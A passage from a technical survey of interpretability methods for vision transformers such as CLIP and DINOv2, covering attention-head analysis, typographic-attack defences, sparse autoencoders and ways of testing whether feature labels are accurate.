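The first bracket depends on the image, while the second depends only on the weights and gives the direction in the shared space to which that head maps the neuron's output.

In a 12-layer ViT-B/32, these effects were largest for neurons in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct contributions. Each neuron mattered for less than 2% of images. Mean-ablating a neuron's effect on all other images left accuracy almost unchanged, but mean-ablating it on the 100 images where it was largest clearly reduced accuracy.

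Mean-ablating the second-order effects of all layer-9 neurons reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%, whereas ablating their activations reduced it only to 52.3%. Some of this gap arises because the second-order calculation holds later components fixed, so they cannot compensate. The larger drop measures how much information takes the second-order route, and the smaller one is closer to what the network would lose without the neurons.

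Gandelsman and colleagues then approximate each neuron's effect by a single direction, multiplied by a number that varies from image to image. In layer 9, the leading direction accounts for only 48.2% of the variance in the effects, yet substituting the approximation hardly changed accuracy. They describe the direction as a weighted sum of text vectors from a pool of up to 30,000 common words or about 28,000 image descriptions. They needed 128 texts per neuron to approach the original accuracy, so the four or so usually shown to readers are a small part of the full description. One neuron's list contains "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet", and the images on which it has the strongest effect include both cars and boats, an example of the polysemanticity that sparse autoencoders try to resolve.

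The study also used the descriptions to predict mistakes. To make CLIP confuse dogs with deer, the researchers found words that important neurons linked to "deer", asked a language model to write scenes containing those words and a dog, and generated the pictures. They manually removed pictures that showed a deer or lacked a dog. CLIP called an average of 22.7 out of 100 pictures deer, compared with 6.3 when the words came from ordinary ablation effects and 0.3 when they came from random neurons. For four other pairs of classes, the success rate was between 5.3 and 8.0 out of 100. The descriptions therefore contain information about the network's behaviour, although most of the predicted mistakes did not occur.

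### Models without a text encoder

A supervised classifier or a DINO model has no text space in which to read its components. Balasubramanian and colleagues train a linear map fᵢ for each component's contribution cᵢ, so that the mapped contributions add up to CLIP's vector for the same image:

loss = 1 − cos(Σ fᵢ(cᵢ), z_CLIP) + λ Σ ‖fᵢᵀfᵢ − I‖

The second term keeps each map close to a rotation. A map that could stretch some directions more than others might make a component that mainly encodes shape seem to encode texture.

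They checked the translation on DeiT, a supervised ViT whose classification head supplies a vector for each ImageNet class. They ran TextSpan with those vectors to get a reference list of ten classes per component. After translation to CLIP's space, 18.5% of the classes on average matched the reference list exactly. Without the rotation term the figure was 15.5%, and with one map shared by all components it was 8%. Some of the other classes were near matches, but any single label from this method is fairly unreliable.

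Balasubramanian and colleagues score every pairing of component and property instead of giving each component a role. They describe a property with several example texts, such as "spotted", "striped" and "checkered", and measure how well the component's contribution correlates with the full image vector within the space those texts span. In the models trained on ImageNet, many components encoded the same property. In Swin and MaxViT, two larger designs that restrict attention to parts of the image, individual components often responded weakly to a property that several could encode together.

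The scores were still good enough to select components for ablation. Ablating the ten components most specific to location raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in all six models tested. Accuracy rose from 50.7% to 74.4% in CLIP, from 80.0% to 91.1% in DINO, from 73.3% to 81.5% in DeiT, and from 96.7% to 97.8% in DINOv2, which had little room to improve. These figures compare each model only with itself before ablation, and random ablation had already helped some CLIP models considerably.

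### From a fitting text to a function

A sentence that fits a head's output describes what the head tends to produce on a particular set of images. Establishing that this is the head's function also requires showing that the description holds on other images, that the rest of the network uses the output, and that a different description would not fit as well.

Newer work supports the first requirement for many heads. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) analyzes a head's weights without running any images. It uses singular value decomposition to split the weights into pairs of directions, one that the head reads and one that it writes, and matches the strongest pairs to concepts. The results agreed with TextSpan's for many heads, and one head again had directions for individual letters. Using only weights avoids a problem with labels based on activations, which can be wrong if the image collection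 lacks the relevant concept. But the method doesn't show how often the head writes in those directions on real images, or what depends on them.

Deciding whether a list of sentences has a theme takes judgement. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) points out that TextSpan returns descriptions without naming a concept, and proposes a score for how well a head's descriptions agree with an assigned label. The score makes labelling more systematic, but coherence is still a property of the descriptions, not necessarily of the head.

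Group labels can also depend on the model. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) sorts heads by whether they relate to the bird, the background or both. TextSpan's descriptions matched the first two groups. For the heads related to both, the descriptions were about backgrounds in ViT-B and ViT-H, and kinds of object in ViT-L.

Ablation tests whether the network uses a head, but the result needs a suitable comparison. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed each of the 144 heads in a ViT-B CLIP model in turn and measured how well the model retrieved matching images and texts. Removing a single head raised average recall by as much as 1.2%, and removing all the individually harmful heads together raised it further. A researcher who had labeled one of these heads "background" might have taken the gain as confirmation of the label, so a better test predicts what will get worse as well as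 what will improve.

The method is spreading beyond CLIP's image encoder. A chapter of *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), based on a 2025 paper by Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, relates TextSpan to matching pursuit, which rebuilds a signal from a few entries in a fixed dictionary. The chapter uses a language model's vocabulary as the dictionary to find heads that specialise in concepts such as colours or numbers, then intervenes on those heads.

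### Typographic attacks as a causal test

The head that Joseph patched to turn a "tabby cat" prediction into "Border collie" gathers information from the cat's ears and face, but the case rests on only one pair of images. Typographic attacks, in which words written in a picture cause a model to misclassify it, allow a test on thousands of images. For example, CLIP may classify a banana with "firearm" written on it as a firearm. The researcher can add the text while leaving the object in place, and knows which patches contain the text. If certain heads process text, removing them should weaken the attack and impair word recognition, but leave object recognition intact.

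*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) first used linear probes on the CLS token to locate the information. The object's class became gradually easier to decode over the layers, while the class named by the text became decodable abruptly in the second half of the network. Attention blocks added the information about the text and MLP blocks tended to obscure it, so the search covered only attention heads.

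They then added text to the bottom two rows of patches in 10,000 photographs and calculated a score for each head, averaged here over images:

T = (CLS attention on text patches) / (CLS attention on all patches)

A few heads in the second half of each model had exceptionally high scores. The procedure tries removing each head in turn, starting with the highest score. It keeps a removal if accuracy on attacked images improves, and skips the head otherwise. It stops when accuracy on ordinary images would fall by one percentage point or after ten skips in a row. Removing a head means setting its output at the CLS position to zero. The patch tokens still receive the head's output. Later layers receive the altered CLS vector, so this ablation includes indirect effects, unlike the Waterbirds test.

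The resulting sets contain 8 to 29 heads. The table's accuracy figures for attacked images come from a 100-class subset of ImageNet with misleading words added to the images. The last column gives accuracy at picking the word shown in an image from a short list, before and after the removal.

| Model | Heads removed | Attacked images, original | Attacked images, Dyslexify | Attacked images, text blurred | Word recognition |
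|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 46.94% | 66.84% | 68.52% | 55.53% → 25.03% |
| ViT-L | 29 | 51.90% | 72.22% | 75.12% | 65.77% → 35.50% |
| ViT-H | 24 | 54.08% | 75.34% | 79.98% | 63.50% → 51.27% |
| ViT-G | 29 | 46.70% | 68.76% | 79.56% | 65.10% → 51.40% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.90% | 78.64% | 80.84% | 74.84% → 54.47% |

Accuracy on the same classes without added text stayed within one point of the original. The largest loss on any ordinary dataset was 1.74 points, for ViT-L on types of aircraft. Because the procedure selects heads that improve accuracy on attacked ImageNet images, the gain on that kind of image is partly a result of the selection itself. The gains of 9 to 31 points on photographs of real objects with handwritten notes attached are stronger evidence, as is the fall in word recognition, which the selection never used. The models kept some ability to read, which suggests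 that other parts of them also carry information about text.

In a second intervention, Hufe and colleagues changed the selected heads' attention instead of deleting their output. They fixed the share of attention that went from the CLS token to itself and rescaled the rest. The attack weakened as this share rose and less attention went to the patches. Even without this intervention, the highest-scoring head in ViT-B attends more to patches when an image contains text. Many of the supposedly text-free images on which it did so had watermarks or copyright notices.

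That head is in layer 6, so TextSpan would have missed it. TextSpan was restricted to the last four layers because earlier heads have little direct effect. Its letter heads are late heads that write letter-related directions into the output, while Dyslexify finds heads that let text change the answer. The two sets of heads may belong to the same process.

Detecting text with a separate program and blurring it worked better than Dyslexify at every model size, and barely affected ordinary images. However, blurring has to run on every new image, whereas removing heads adds no computation once the search is done. In a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, misleading text reduced accuracy on a melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the selected heads raised it to 81.4%. Later defences also start by locating the response to text inside the model. *Towards Robustness against Typographic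 Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) does this without training, and *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) does it without labels. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) uses circuits of connections to steer a model.

The defence also applies to fewer systems because it removes a head's output only at the CLS position. Many systems that answer questions about images pass CLIP's patch tokens to a language model, and the selected heads can still write information about the text into those tokens.

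## Learning features with sparse autoencoders

A common explanation for polysemantic neurons, such as the one in CLIP linked to both cars and boats, is that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions, so it has to store them as overlapping directions, only a few of which are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to recover these directions from a large collection of activations, without anyone having to decide in advance which properties to look for.

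### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use a standard version:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

Here x is an activation vector, perhaps 768 numbers wide, and f is a much longer list of feature values, 24,576 in their case. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's value, adds up the results and adds a bias b. Training minimises

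loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ ‖f‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature values multiplied by λ, and it pushes most of them to exactly zero. Stevens and colleagues keep every column of W_dec at length one, because otherwise halving the feature values and doubling the column lengths would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

The penalty also weakens the features that should be active. If a single feature has true strength a, the loss (a − f)² + λf is smallest at f = a − λ/2, so the SAE underestimates it. The Top-k variant avoids this by dropping the penalty. It keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero:

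f = ReLU(TopK(W_enc (x − b) + c))

The researcher now controls the number of active features directly, but every patch gets the same number, whether it shows blank sky or a crowded street. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, relax this constraint with a Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested dolls. During training, it reconstructs each activation several times from the k strongest features, with k = 64, 128, 256 and so on up to the whole dictionary, and adds up the errors. The strongest features must therefore give a rough reconstruction by themselves, and the weaker ones refine it. After training, the number of active features can vary from image to image.

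### A patch rebuilt from three features

Suppose a network has width 4, the bias b is zero, and a patch showing a blue jay's wing has the activation x = (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0.2). The dictionary has six features, and the encoder gives three of them a value above zero:

| Feature | Value | Direction | Value × direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 2.0 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (2.0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Feathers | 1.5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (0.9, 1.2, 0, 0) |
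| Stripe | 0.5 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0.5, 0) |
| Reconstruction | | | (2.9, 1.2, 0.5, 0) |

The error is (0.1, 0, −0.1, 0.2), with a squared length of 0.06. The feature values add up to 4.0, so with λ = 0.01 the loss is 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10. A Top-k SAE with k = 2 would drop the stripe, raising the squared error to 0.21. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes real CLIP activations in the same form, as a bias plus a sparse sum of unit-length vectors.

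### Tokens, layers and training images

An SAE can learn from patch tokens, the CLS token or both. Features learned from patches can be located in the image. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains its PatchSAE on every patch as well as the CLS token. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) uses only the CLS token, which is closer to a classifier's input. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses all the tokens of a DINOv2 model. The study by Joseph and colleagues that accompanies the Prisma toolkit includes SAEs of each kind.

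| Study | Model | Layer | Tokens | Features | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/32, DINO ViT-B | All 12 | CLS, patches or both | 49,152 | ImageNet |
| Stevens and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/16, DINOv2 ViT-B | 11 of 12 | Patches | 24,576 | ImageNet |
| Lim and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 11 of 12 | Both | 49,152 | ImageNet |
| Zaigrajew and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/16 | Output | One vector per image | 4,096 to 24,576 | CC3M, a set of captioned web images |
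| Olson and colleagues | DINOv2, CLIP, a ResNet | Output; all 40 for DINOv2 | CLS | 8 to 32 times the width | ImageNet |
| Fel and colleagues | DINOv2 ViT-B | Output | All | 32,000 | ImageNet |

The six studies often use CLIP or a DINO model, a layer at or near the output, and ImageNet. None trains an SAE on a standard supervised ViT. Newer work makes similar choices. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) also studies CLIP, and *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds I-JEPA, another self-supervised model, to CLIP and DINOv2.

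SAEs trained on different layers learn different kinds of features. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs on layers 2, 5, 8 and 11 of CLIP and compared the features that activated most strongly on one patch of a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge. Those in layer 11 represented the bridge, those in layers 5 and 8 responded to its triangular shape, and those in layer 2 were hard to interpret.

The effect of layer also depends on token type. In one set of SAEs that Joseph and colleagues trained only on the CLS token, about 4% of features were ever active after the first layer and almost all were after the last. This makes sense if the early CLS vector is nearly the same for every image, and Raghu and colleagues found that this vector receives only small additions in the first half of the network. Joseph and colleagues report the opposite trend for patches, but the evidence is uneven. The share of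 active features was 85%, 100% and 56% in the last three layers, and the sparsity coefficient λ varied greatly between layers.

Features learned from ImageNet carry over to other image collections. One of Lim and colleagues' features, for hockey and skating, responded to a hockey game in the background of a food photograph. On collections of flowers and pets, where the concept was missing, the feature was only weakly active and its top images had no clear theme. A concept that is rare in the training images may never get a feature, which is harder to notice than a feature whose concept is missing from a new collection.

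### Naming a feature

An SAE returns numbered directions, and a person or program has to name them. Lim and colleagues find the images that activate a feature most across their patches, and use these "reference images" to infer what it represents. Weighting each patch by the feature's value shows which part of the picture is responsible. They also measure how widely the activation spreads over the ImageNet classes. If p_c is the share of a feature's total activation that comes from class c, the label entropy is

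H = −Σ p_c log p_c

An entropy of zero means all of a feature's reference images belong to one class. Features for a style or colour have high entropy, but so do noisy features. Lim and colleagues could not interpret many of the high-entropy features that were rarely and weakly active. Some interpretable features responded to writing as well as pictures, including one that detected the word "MILK".

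Features learned from CLIP's output can be named more quickly, because each one is a direction in the embedding space that images and text share. Zaigrajew and colleagues compare each direction with the vectors of common words. They accept a word as a feature's name if the cosine similarity is above 0.42 and at least twice that of the next-best word, and if no other feature matches the word better. Only 140 of the 6,144 features in their main Matryoshka SAE passed.

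This count depends heavily on the procedure. The word list contains "blue", "blau" and "bleu", so a good feature for blue could fail the test against the second-best word. Zaigrajew and colleagues also leave the SAE's bias in the word vectors when they compare them. When they subtracted it, the highest similarities were only about 0.15 to 0.2, well below the threshold. Neither method shows that a name is right. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* and similar studies test that separately.

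### How sparse vision features are

The Prisma toolkit provides one interface to more than 75 image and video transformers. It can record and alter activations, train SAEs, and train transcoders, which imitate an MLP block instead of reconstructing a single vector. Joseph and colleagues released it with more than 80 trained SAEs and some ViTs with only one to four layers for trying out ideas. They found that vision SAEs seem much less sparse than language SAEs. In CLIP, more than 500 features were active per patch, compared with 12 to 74 per token in the language model GPT-2 Small, at similar reconstruction quality.

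They suggest that images may contain denser information, or that training methods borrowed from language may suit images poorly. They also point out that CLIP divides an image into about 50 patches, while GPT-2 reads 1,024 tokens. Dividing 500 by this roughly 20-fold difference gives 25, which is within the language range. But the calculation assumes that a photograph and a long passage of text hold similar amounts of information, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

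The number of active features also depends on how the SAE is trained. The SAEs that Joseph and colleagues trained on all tokens averaged between 718 and 2,068 active features in the residual stream and explained 91% to 99% of the variance. The residual stream has 768 dimensions, so 768 independent directions are enough to represent any vector in it exactly, and a description that uses 2,068 features hardly simplifies it. With a stronger penalty on one late layer, only 89 features were active per patch. The SAE then explained 72% of the variance, yet the model's loss barely changed. Fel and colleagues allowed eight features per token and still explained more than 88% of the variance, but they used a different model, DINOv2, and a different kind of dictionary.

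Zaigrajew and colleagues measured the trade-off more directly, on one CLIP model with 6,144 features. The last column counts the features that passed their naming tests.

| SAE | Features at zero | Variance unexplained | Named features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, λ = 0.001 | 55.3% | 0.2% | 8 |
| ReLU, λ = 0.003 | 64.9% | 0.4% | 29 |
| Top-k, k = 64 | 95.0% | 17.2% | 238 |
| Top-k, k = 256 | 90.0% | 1.1% | 134 |
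| Matryoshka, more weight on small k | 82.9% | 0.7% | 140 |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 74.8% | 0.2% | 125 |

The Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations well and are sparser than the ReLU SAEs, but 82.9% zeros still leaves about 1,050 features active per image, more than the 768 dimensions of the vector they describe. The figures for the Top-k SAEs look odd, since 64 active features out of 6,144 would leave 99% at zero. The SAE with the worst reconstruction did best on the naming test, so the choice of SAE might depend on whether a researcher wants readable features or an accurate copy of the activation.

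### Reconstructions that lower the loss

Joseph and colleagues found that replacing a model's activations with SAE reconstructions sometimes lowers the loss slightly, even though the reconstructions are imperfect. They suggest that the SAE removes noise. The effect in CLIP is very small. In the last layer, a Top-k SAE on the CLS token reduced the cross-entropy from 6.7622 to 6.7578. Assigning equal probability to 1,000 classes gives ln 1000 = 6.908, so the original model was already close to chance by this measure. CLIP classifies ImageNet far better than chance, so the high loss probably arises because the similarity scores entered the softmax without CLIP's usual scaling. In DINO, where the baseline was a more ordinary 1.885, the SAE at the best layer lowered the loss to 1.869 and the one at the worst layer raised it to 2.006.

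PatchSAE shows the same effect on another measure. With its reconstructions, CLIP's loss for matching images with text fell from 1.962 to 1.885. But when Lim and colleagues used the reconstructions to classify ImageNet images, accuracy fell from 68.25% to 64.82%. A lower loss is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has cleaned up the representation.

### Testing a feature by editing it

Stevens and colleagues use SAEs to form a guess about what a model relies on and then test it. They encode the activation, record the reconstruction error, change one feature's value, decode, and add the error back. Keeping the error means that the edit changes only the chosen feature. In the worked example, setting "blue" from 2.0 to zero gives

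x′ = x − 2.0 × (1, 0, 0, 0) = (1.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0.2)

A linear classifier trained on CLIP recognised 200 species of bird with 79.9% accuracy. Suppressing a "blue feathers" feature changed its answer for one photograph from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. Suppressing a feature for a black necklace changed another answer from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler.

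In a second task, a linear head on DINOv2 labelled every patch of a scene. Suppressing a "sand" feature in all patches changed the labels on a beach to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other labels almost unchanged. Suppressing a "car" feature also removed the label from a van, so "car" was a somewhat too narrow name for the feature.

These edits are proper interventions, and the new answers are sensible. But they are individual examples that the researchers found by exploring features by hand. Stevens and colleagues don't report how often such an edit fails, or how often suppressing an unrelated feature of similar strength would also change the answer.

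They also compared the dictionaries of CLIP and DINOv2. CLIP had a feature for Brazil that was active on images of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not on images of Machu Picchu. The closest candidate in DINOv2 responded mostly to lamps. They attribute the difference to CLIP's training on text, which is plausible, but the models also learned from different images. A concept missing from one dictionary may also still be present in the model, perhaps spread over several features.

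### What changes when CLIP is adapted

Researchers often adapt CLIP to a new task by adding a few trainable tokens to its input while keeping its weights frozen. Lim and colleagues asked whether one such method, MaPLe, makes CLIP detect new things or connects what it already detects to the right classes. They first checked that PatchSAE's features matter for classification. For each ImageNet class, they found the features active on the most patches. Removing these features from the model's representations of images in that class sharply reduced accuracy, while removing the same number of random features had little effect. Keeping only these features preserved much of the accuracy, but that test is less convincing because the features were chosen using the image's true class and so carry information about the answer.

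Lim and colleagues then applied one dictionary, trained on ordinary CLIP, to both ordinary CLIP and the version adapted with MaPLe, on 11 datasets. On a dataset of flowers, MaPLe raised accuracy from 56.32% to 88.07% on the classes it had trained on. On average, about 10.8 features per class were highly active both before and after adaptation, and only 0.01 became highly active through it. Most datasets showed the same pattern. The exception was EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where 6.9 features per class stayed highly active and 4.1 became highly active. The researchers conclude that adaptation mostly reassigns existing concepts to classes.

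A dictionary trained on the original CLIP is biased towards this result, because a concept found only in the adapted model would have no entry of its own. As a partial check, the researchers also trained an SAE on a MaPLe model adapted to ImageNet, and the feature-removal tests gave similar results. The conclusion is also less surprising for a method that leaves the weights unchanged than it would be for full fine-tuning, which they did not test. MaPLe also adapts the text encoder, so some of the reassignment may happen there.

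### Class hierarchy and transfer to new images

The ImageNet classes belong to WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a tree, with Pembroke corgi under corgi and corgi under dog. Olson and colleagues used the tree to check whether SAE features match broader categories. For the set of classes that activate a feature, they find the smallest category containing all of them, and then compute

coverage = (classes that activate the feature) / (classes in the category)

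A feature active on grey whales and killer whales, the only whales in ImageNet, has a coverage of 1. If it were also active on one kind of shark, the smallest category containing all three would be far larger, so this single stray class would sharply lower the feature's coverage.

Training one SAE on each of DINOv2's 40 layers gave 491,520 features in all. Of these, 479 had a coverage above 0.99, compared with six of 491,520 random directions and none of the model's 61,440 original units. Layer 36 had 90 features that each perfectly covered a group of several classes, such as sharks and rays, woodwind instruments, or warships. The SAEs therefore find categories that nobody labelled for them. However, only about one feature in a thousand has coverage above 0.99, and some of the advantage over the original units may arise because SAE features are more often exactly zero.

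Olson and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on SAE features instead of the original CLS vectors and tested them on unfamiliar kinds of image. With DINOv2, accuracy rose from 58.19% to 61.83% on photographs chosen to be difficult and from 62.18% to 63.38% on sketches, but fell from 75.15% to 66.31% on paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions. With CLIP, accuracy rose on sketches and fell on the other two sets, and with a ResNet it fell on all three. These results are too mixed to support the paper's general claim that SAE features improve generalisation. The gains that did occur seem to depend on sparsity, because SAEs trained without the sparsity penalty performed about as well as the original vectors.

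### Unstable and model-specific dictionaries

If one trains an ordinary SAE twice on the same activations, the two dictionaries can contain different features. This is a problem for anyone who wants to treat a feature as part of the network, since another run might not find it. An archetypal SAE restricts the directions it can learn. Each one must be a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are not negative and sum to one:

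D = S C

The rows of C are real activations or summaries of them, the rows of S hold the weights, and each row of D is one feature. This means a feature's direction can't lie in a region that no image reaches. Fel and colleagues adopted this method for DINOv2, with C made up of 128,000 cluster centres from the activations of 1.4 million images. They credit the constraint with making dictionaries reproducible. But a constrained search can produce the same dictionary each time even if its features aren't the ones the network uses.

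Universal SAEs give features the same numbering across models, whereas feature 412 of a separately trained CLIP dictionary has nothing to do with feature 412 of a DINOv2 dictionary. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all the models share one list of feature values. Training requires the values computed from one model's activation to reconstruct the other models' activations for the same image. Researchers can then compare how strongly each model represents a given feature. The shared list favours concepts that the models have in common, because a property that only one model represents does little to reduce the total error.

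### DINOv2 concepts and their geometry

Fel and colleagues used their archetypal dictionary of 32,000 concepts to study which concepts different tasks use. A linear head applied to a token's vector is approximately a linear function of the token's concepts, so they measured a concept's importance as its average activation multiplied by how well its direction matches the head's weights. Classification used concepts from across the dictionary. Segmentation, which divides an image into objects, relied on concepts for boundaries, and depth estimation relied on concepts for three groups of depth cues available to a single eye.

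Some concepts important for classification were active everywhere except on the object. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. Naming such features from their top patches can mislead, because those patches would show only background even though the concept counts as evidence for the object.

The usual argument for SAEs assumes that features are sparse and nearly perpendicular to one another. The DINOv2 dictionary only partly fits this assumption. Some concepts came in opposite pairs, like the two ends of one scale, and concepts important for the same task pointed in similar directions. Within a single image, the token vectors formed a smooth, low-dimensional set, even after Fel and colleagues removed positional information.

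"Into the Rabbit Hull" proposes that a token is a sum of several mixtures. It might be mostly "rabbit" among the animals, "brown" among the colours and "fluffy" among the textures, and each concept would be a bounded region around a typical example instead of a direction that extends without limit. Attention is a natural mechanism for this because its output is a sum of weighted averages, but the MLP blocks also write to the residual stream and don't compute averages. The archetypal constraint may also account for some of the pattern, because directions built by averaging real activations tend to resemble one another. If the proposal is right, turning a feature up far enough would push a token out of the region where the concept applies, so a large edit would test an activation the network never produces.

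## Testing whether learned features mean what their labels say

A label that fits a feature's top images can still be wrong about the feature, as with the "Elsewhere" concepts in DINOv2. Researchers have tested labels in several ways, and the results often conflict, largely because the tests measure different things.

### What people can predict from examples

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured how well people understand single units of a network using psychophysics, which infers what people perceive from many simple choices. On each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two further photographs activates the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time. Participants neither saw nor gave a label for the unit, so the test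 measures whether people can predict its behaviour.

The nine models ranged from GoogLeNet, a convolutional network then almost a decade old, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. They included two versions of ViT-B, one trained on ImageNet and one trained on far more images as part of a CLIP model. Zimmermann and colleagues picked 84 units at random from each model and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their checks for attention and repeat participation.

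With photographs as examples, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time, and the figure varied little between models. None of the newer models was easier to predict than GoogLeNet, and the ViT and ConvNeXt models were somewhat harder. Training on more data didn't make models easier to predict overall, although later layers were easier to predict than early ones in the two CLIP models.

The 80% also comes from an easy version of the task, in which the two photographs were among the most and least activating in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two ResNets with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activation. Even that small change reduced accuracy sharply, and units that people predicted well on easy trials were not reliably predictable on harder ones. A label based on the top images may therefore describe only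 the extreme end of a unit's range.

The study tested the networks' own units, not SAE features. But it found no meaningful relation between how sparsely a unit activates and how well people predict it, so sparsity alone may not make SAE features understandable.

### How example images can mislead

Participants did worse with synthetic images made by feature visualisation than with photographs, whichever model the unit came from. On the slightly harder trials, they scored close to chance with synthetic images. Zimmermann and colleagues chose not to use Ghiasi and colleagues' procedure for ViTs because they found one of its steps hard to justify, so their result doesn't directly test the ViT images Ghiasi and colleagues produced.

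*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that feature visualisations can mislead. A visualisation is a synthetic image optimised to activate a unit, with no restriction on its pixels, and this doesn't establish how the unit responds to photographs. For instance, a network could contain a part that recognises synthetic images and makes the unit respond differently to them. The visualisation would still activate the unit, but it would misrepresent how the unit responds to other images.

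Photographs avoid this problem but have their own bias. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that when a researcher keeps every image above some activation threshold, many of those images may lie just above it, because stronger activations are rare. A slightly different threshold can then select different images and suggest a different meaning. They propose giving every natural image some weight, with more for stronger activations:

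q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x))

Here p(x) is how common the image is, s(x) is the feature's activation and β sets how strongly activation counts. In a two-dimensional simulation, they compared this weighting with a threshold that gave the same average activation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the weighted distribution differed from the natural distribution by 0.51, and the thresholded distribution differed from it by 0.62. For real features, they use a diffusion model to generate images from q, so the explanation also depends on what that model has learned about natural images.

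### The monosemanticity score

Human experiments are too expensive to cover whole networks. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, and a single SAE can have several times as many features. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, therefore automate one part of the judgement, namely whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another. A separate image encoder, usually DINOv2, gives the cosine similarity sₙₘ of images n and m. If aₙ is the feature's activation on image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is an average of the similarities in which strongly activating pairs count most:

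MS = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ, over all pairs with n ≠ m

Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on each of two parrot photographs and 0.5 on a photograph of a ruler. The parrot photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler photograph. The score is (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, and without the ruler photograph it would be 0.9.

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead. A feature that is off for most images would then score near zero whatever it responded to. The reported scores of up to 1.00 fit the version above but not the printed one.

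Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgments. They showed 71 annotators the top 16 images for each of two neurons, side by side, and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 pairs, the majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was about 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and above 90% when they differed by more than 0.5.

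In CLIP ViT-L, the original neurons had an average score of 0.0135 in every layer tested. SAE features averaged between 0.03 and 0.23, and the best features in the widest SAEs reached 1.00. Even in an SAE with no more features than the layer has neurons, about 90% of the features outscored the original neurons. Making the SAE sparser raised the average score but worsened reconstruction. With one active feature per image, the average was 0.37 and the SAE explained 31.3% of the variance, compared with 0.07 and 74.9% with 50 active features.

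The way the score is calculated may explain part of the gap between SAE features and original neurons. The original neurons' scores have a standard deviation of at most 0.0004, which suggests that the score doesn't reflect what each neuron responds to. An original neuron is rarely at its minimum, so after rescaling, nearly every pair of images gets a similar weight and the score approaches the average similarity of all images. An SAE feature is off for most images, so its score doesn't have this problem. The scores also depend on the encoder used to measure image similarity. With a CLIP model in place of DINOv2, the same original neurons average 0.48 and the SAE features between 0.52 and 0.63.

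### Scoring features against human annotations

A high monosemanticity score means that a feature's images look alike, but it doesn't say what they have in common. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compare features with concepts that people have already marked in images. They use CUB, a set of bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes such as breast pattern, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes with labelled objects. They treat each feature as simply on or off and measure its agreement with an attribute by the F1 score:

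F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

One attribute may be spread over several features, so a second version of the test combines up to three. It picks the feature that best matches the attribute, sets aside the images this feature covers, and looks for another that matches the rest. The attribute counts as present if any of the chosen features is on. This rule works for a concept that an SAE has split into cases, such as striped bellies on sparrows and striped bellies on hawks, but not for the paper's example of a stripe feature and a belly feature, which indicate a striped belly only when both are on.

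Because a feature can agree with an attribute by coincidence, Klotz and colleagues also built pairs of images that differ in one respect. An image editor changed a bird's breast from plain to spotted, for example, while keeping the bird, its pose and the background, or it removed an umbrella from a street scene. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. For each pair, they record whether the features matched to the added attribute switch on and those matched to the removed attribute switch off:

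TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

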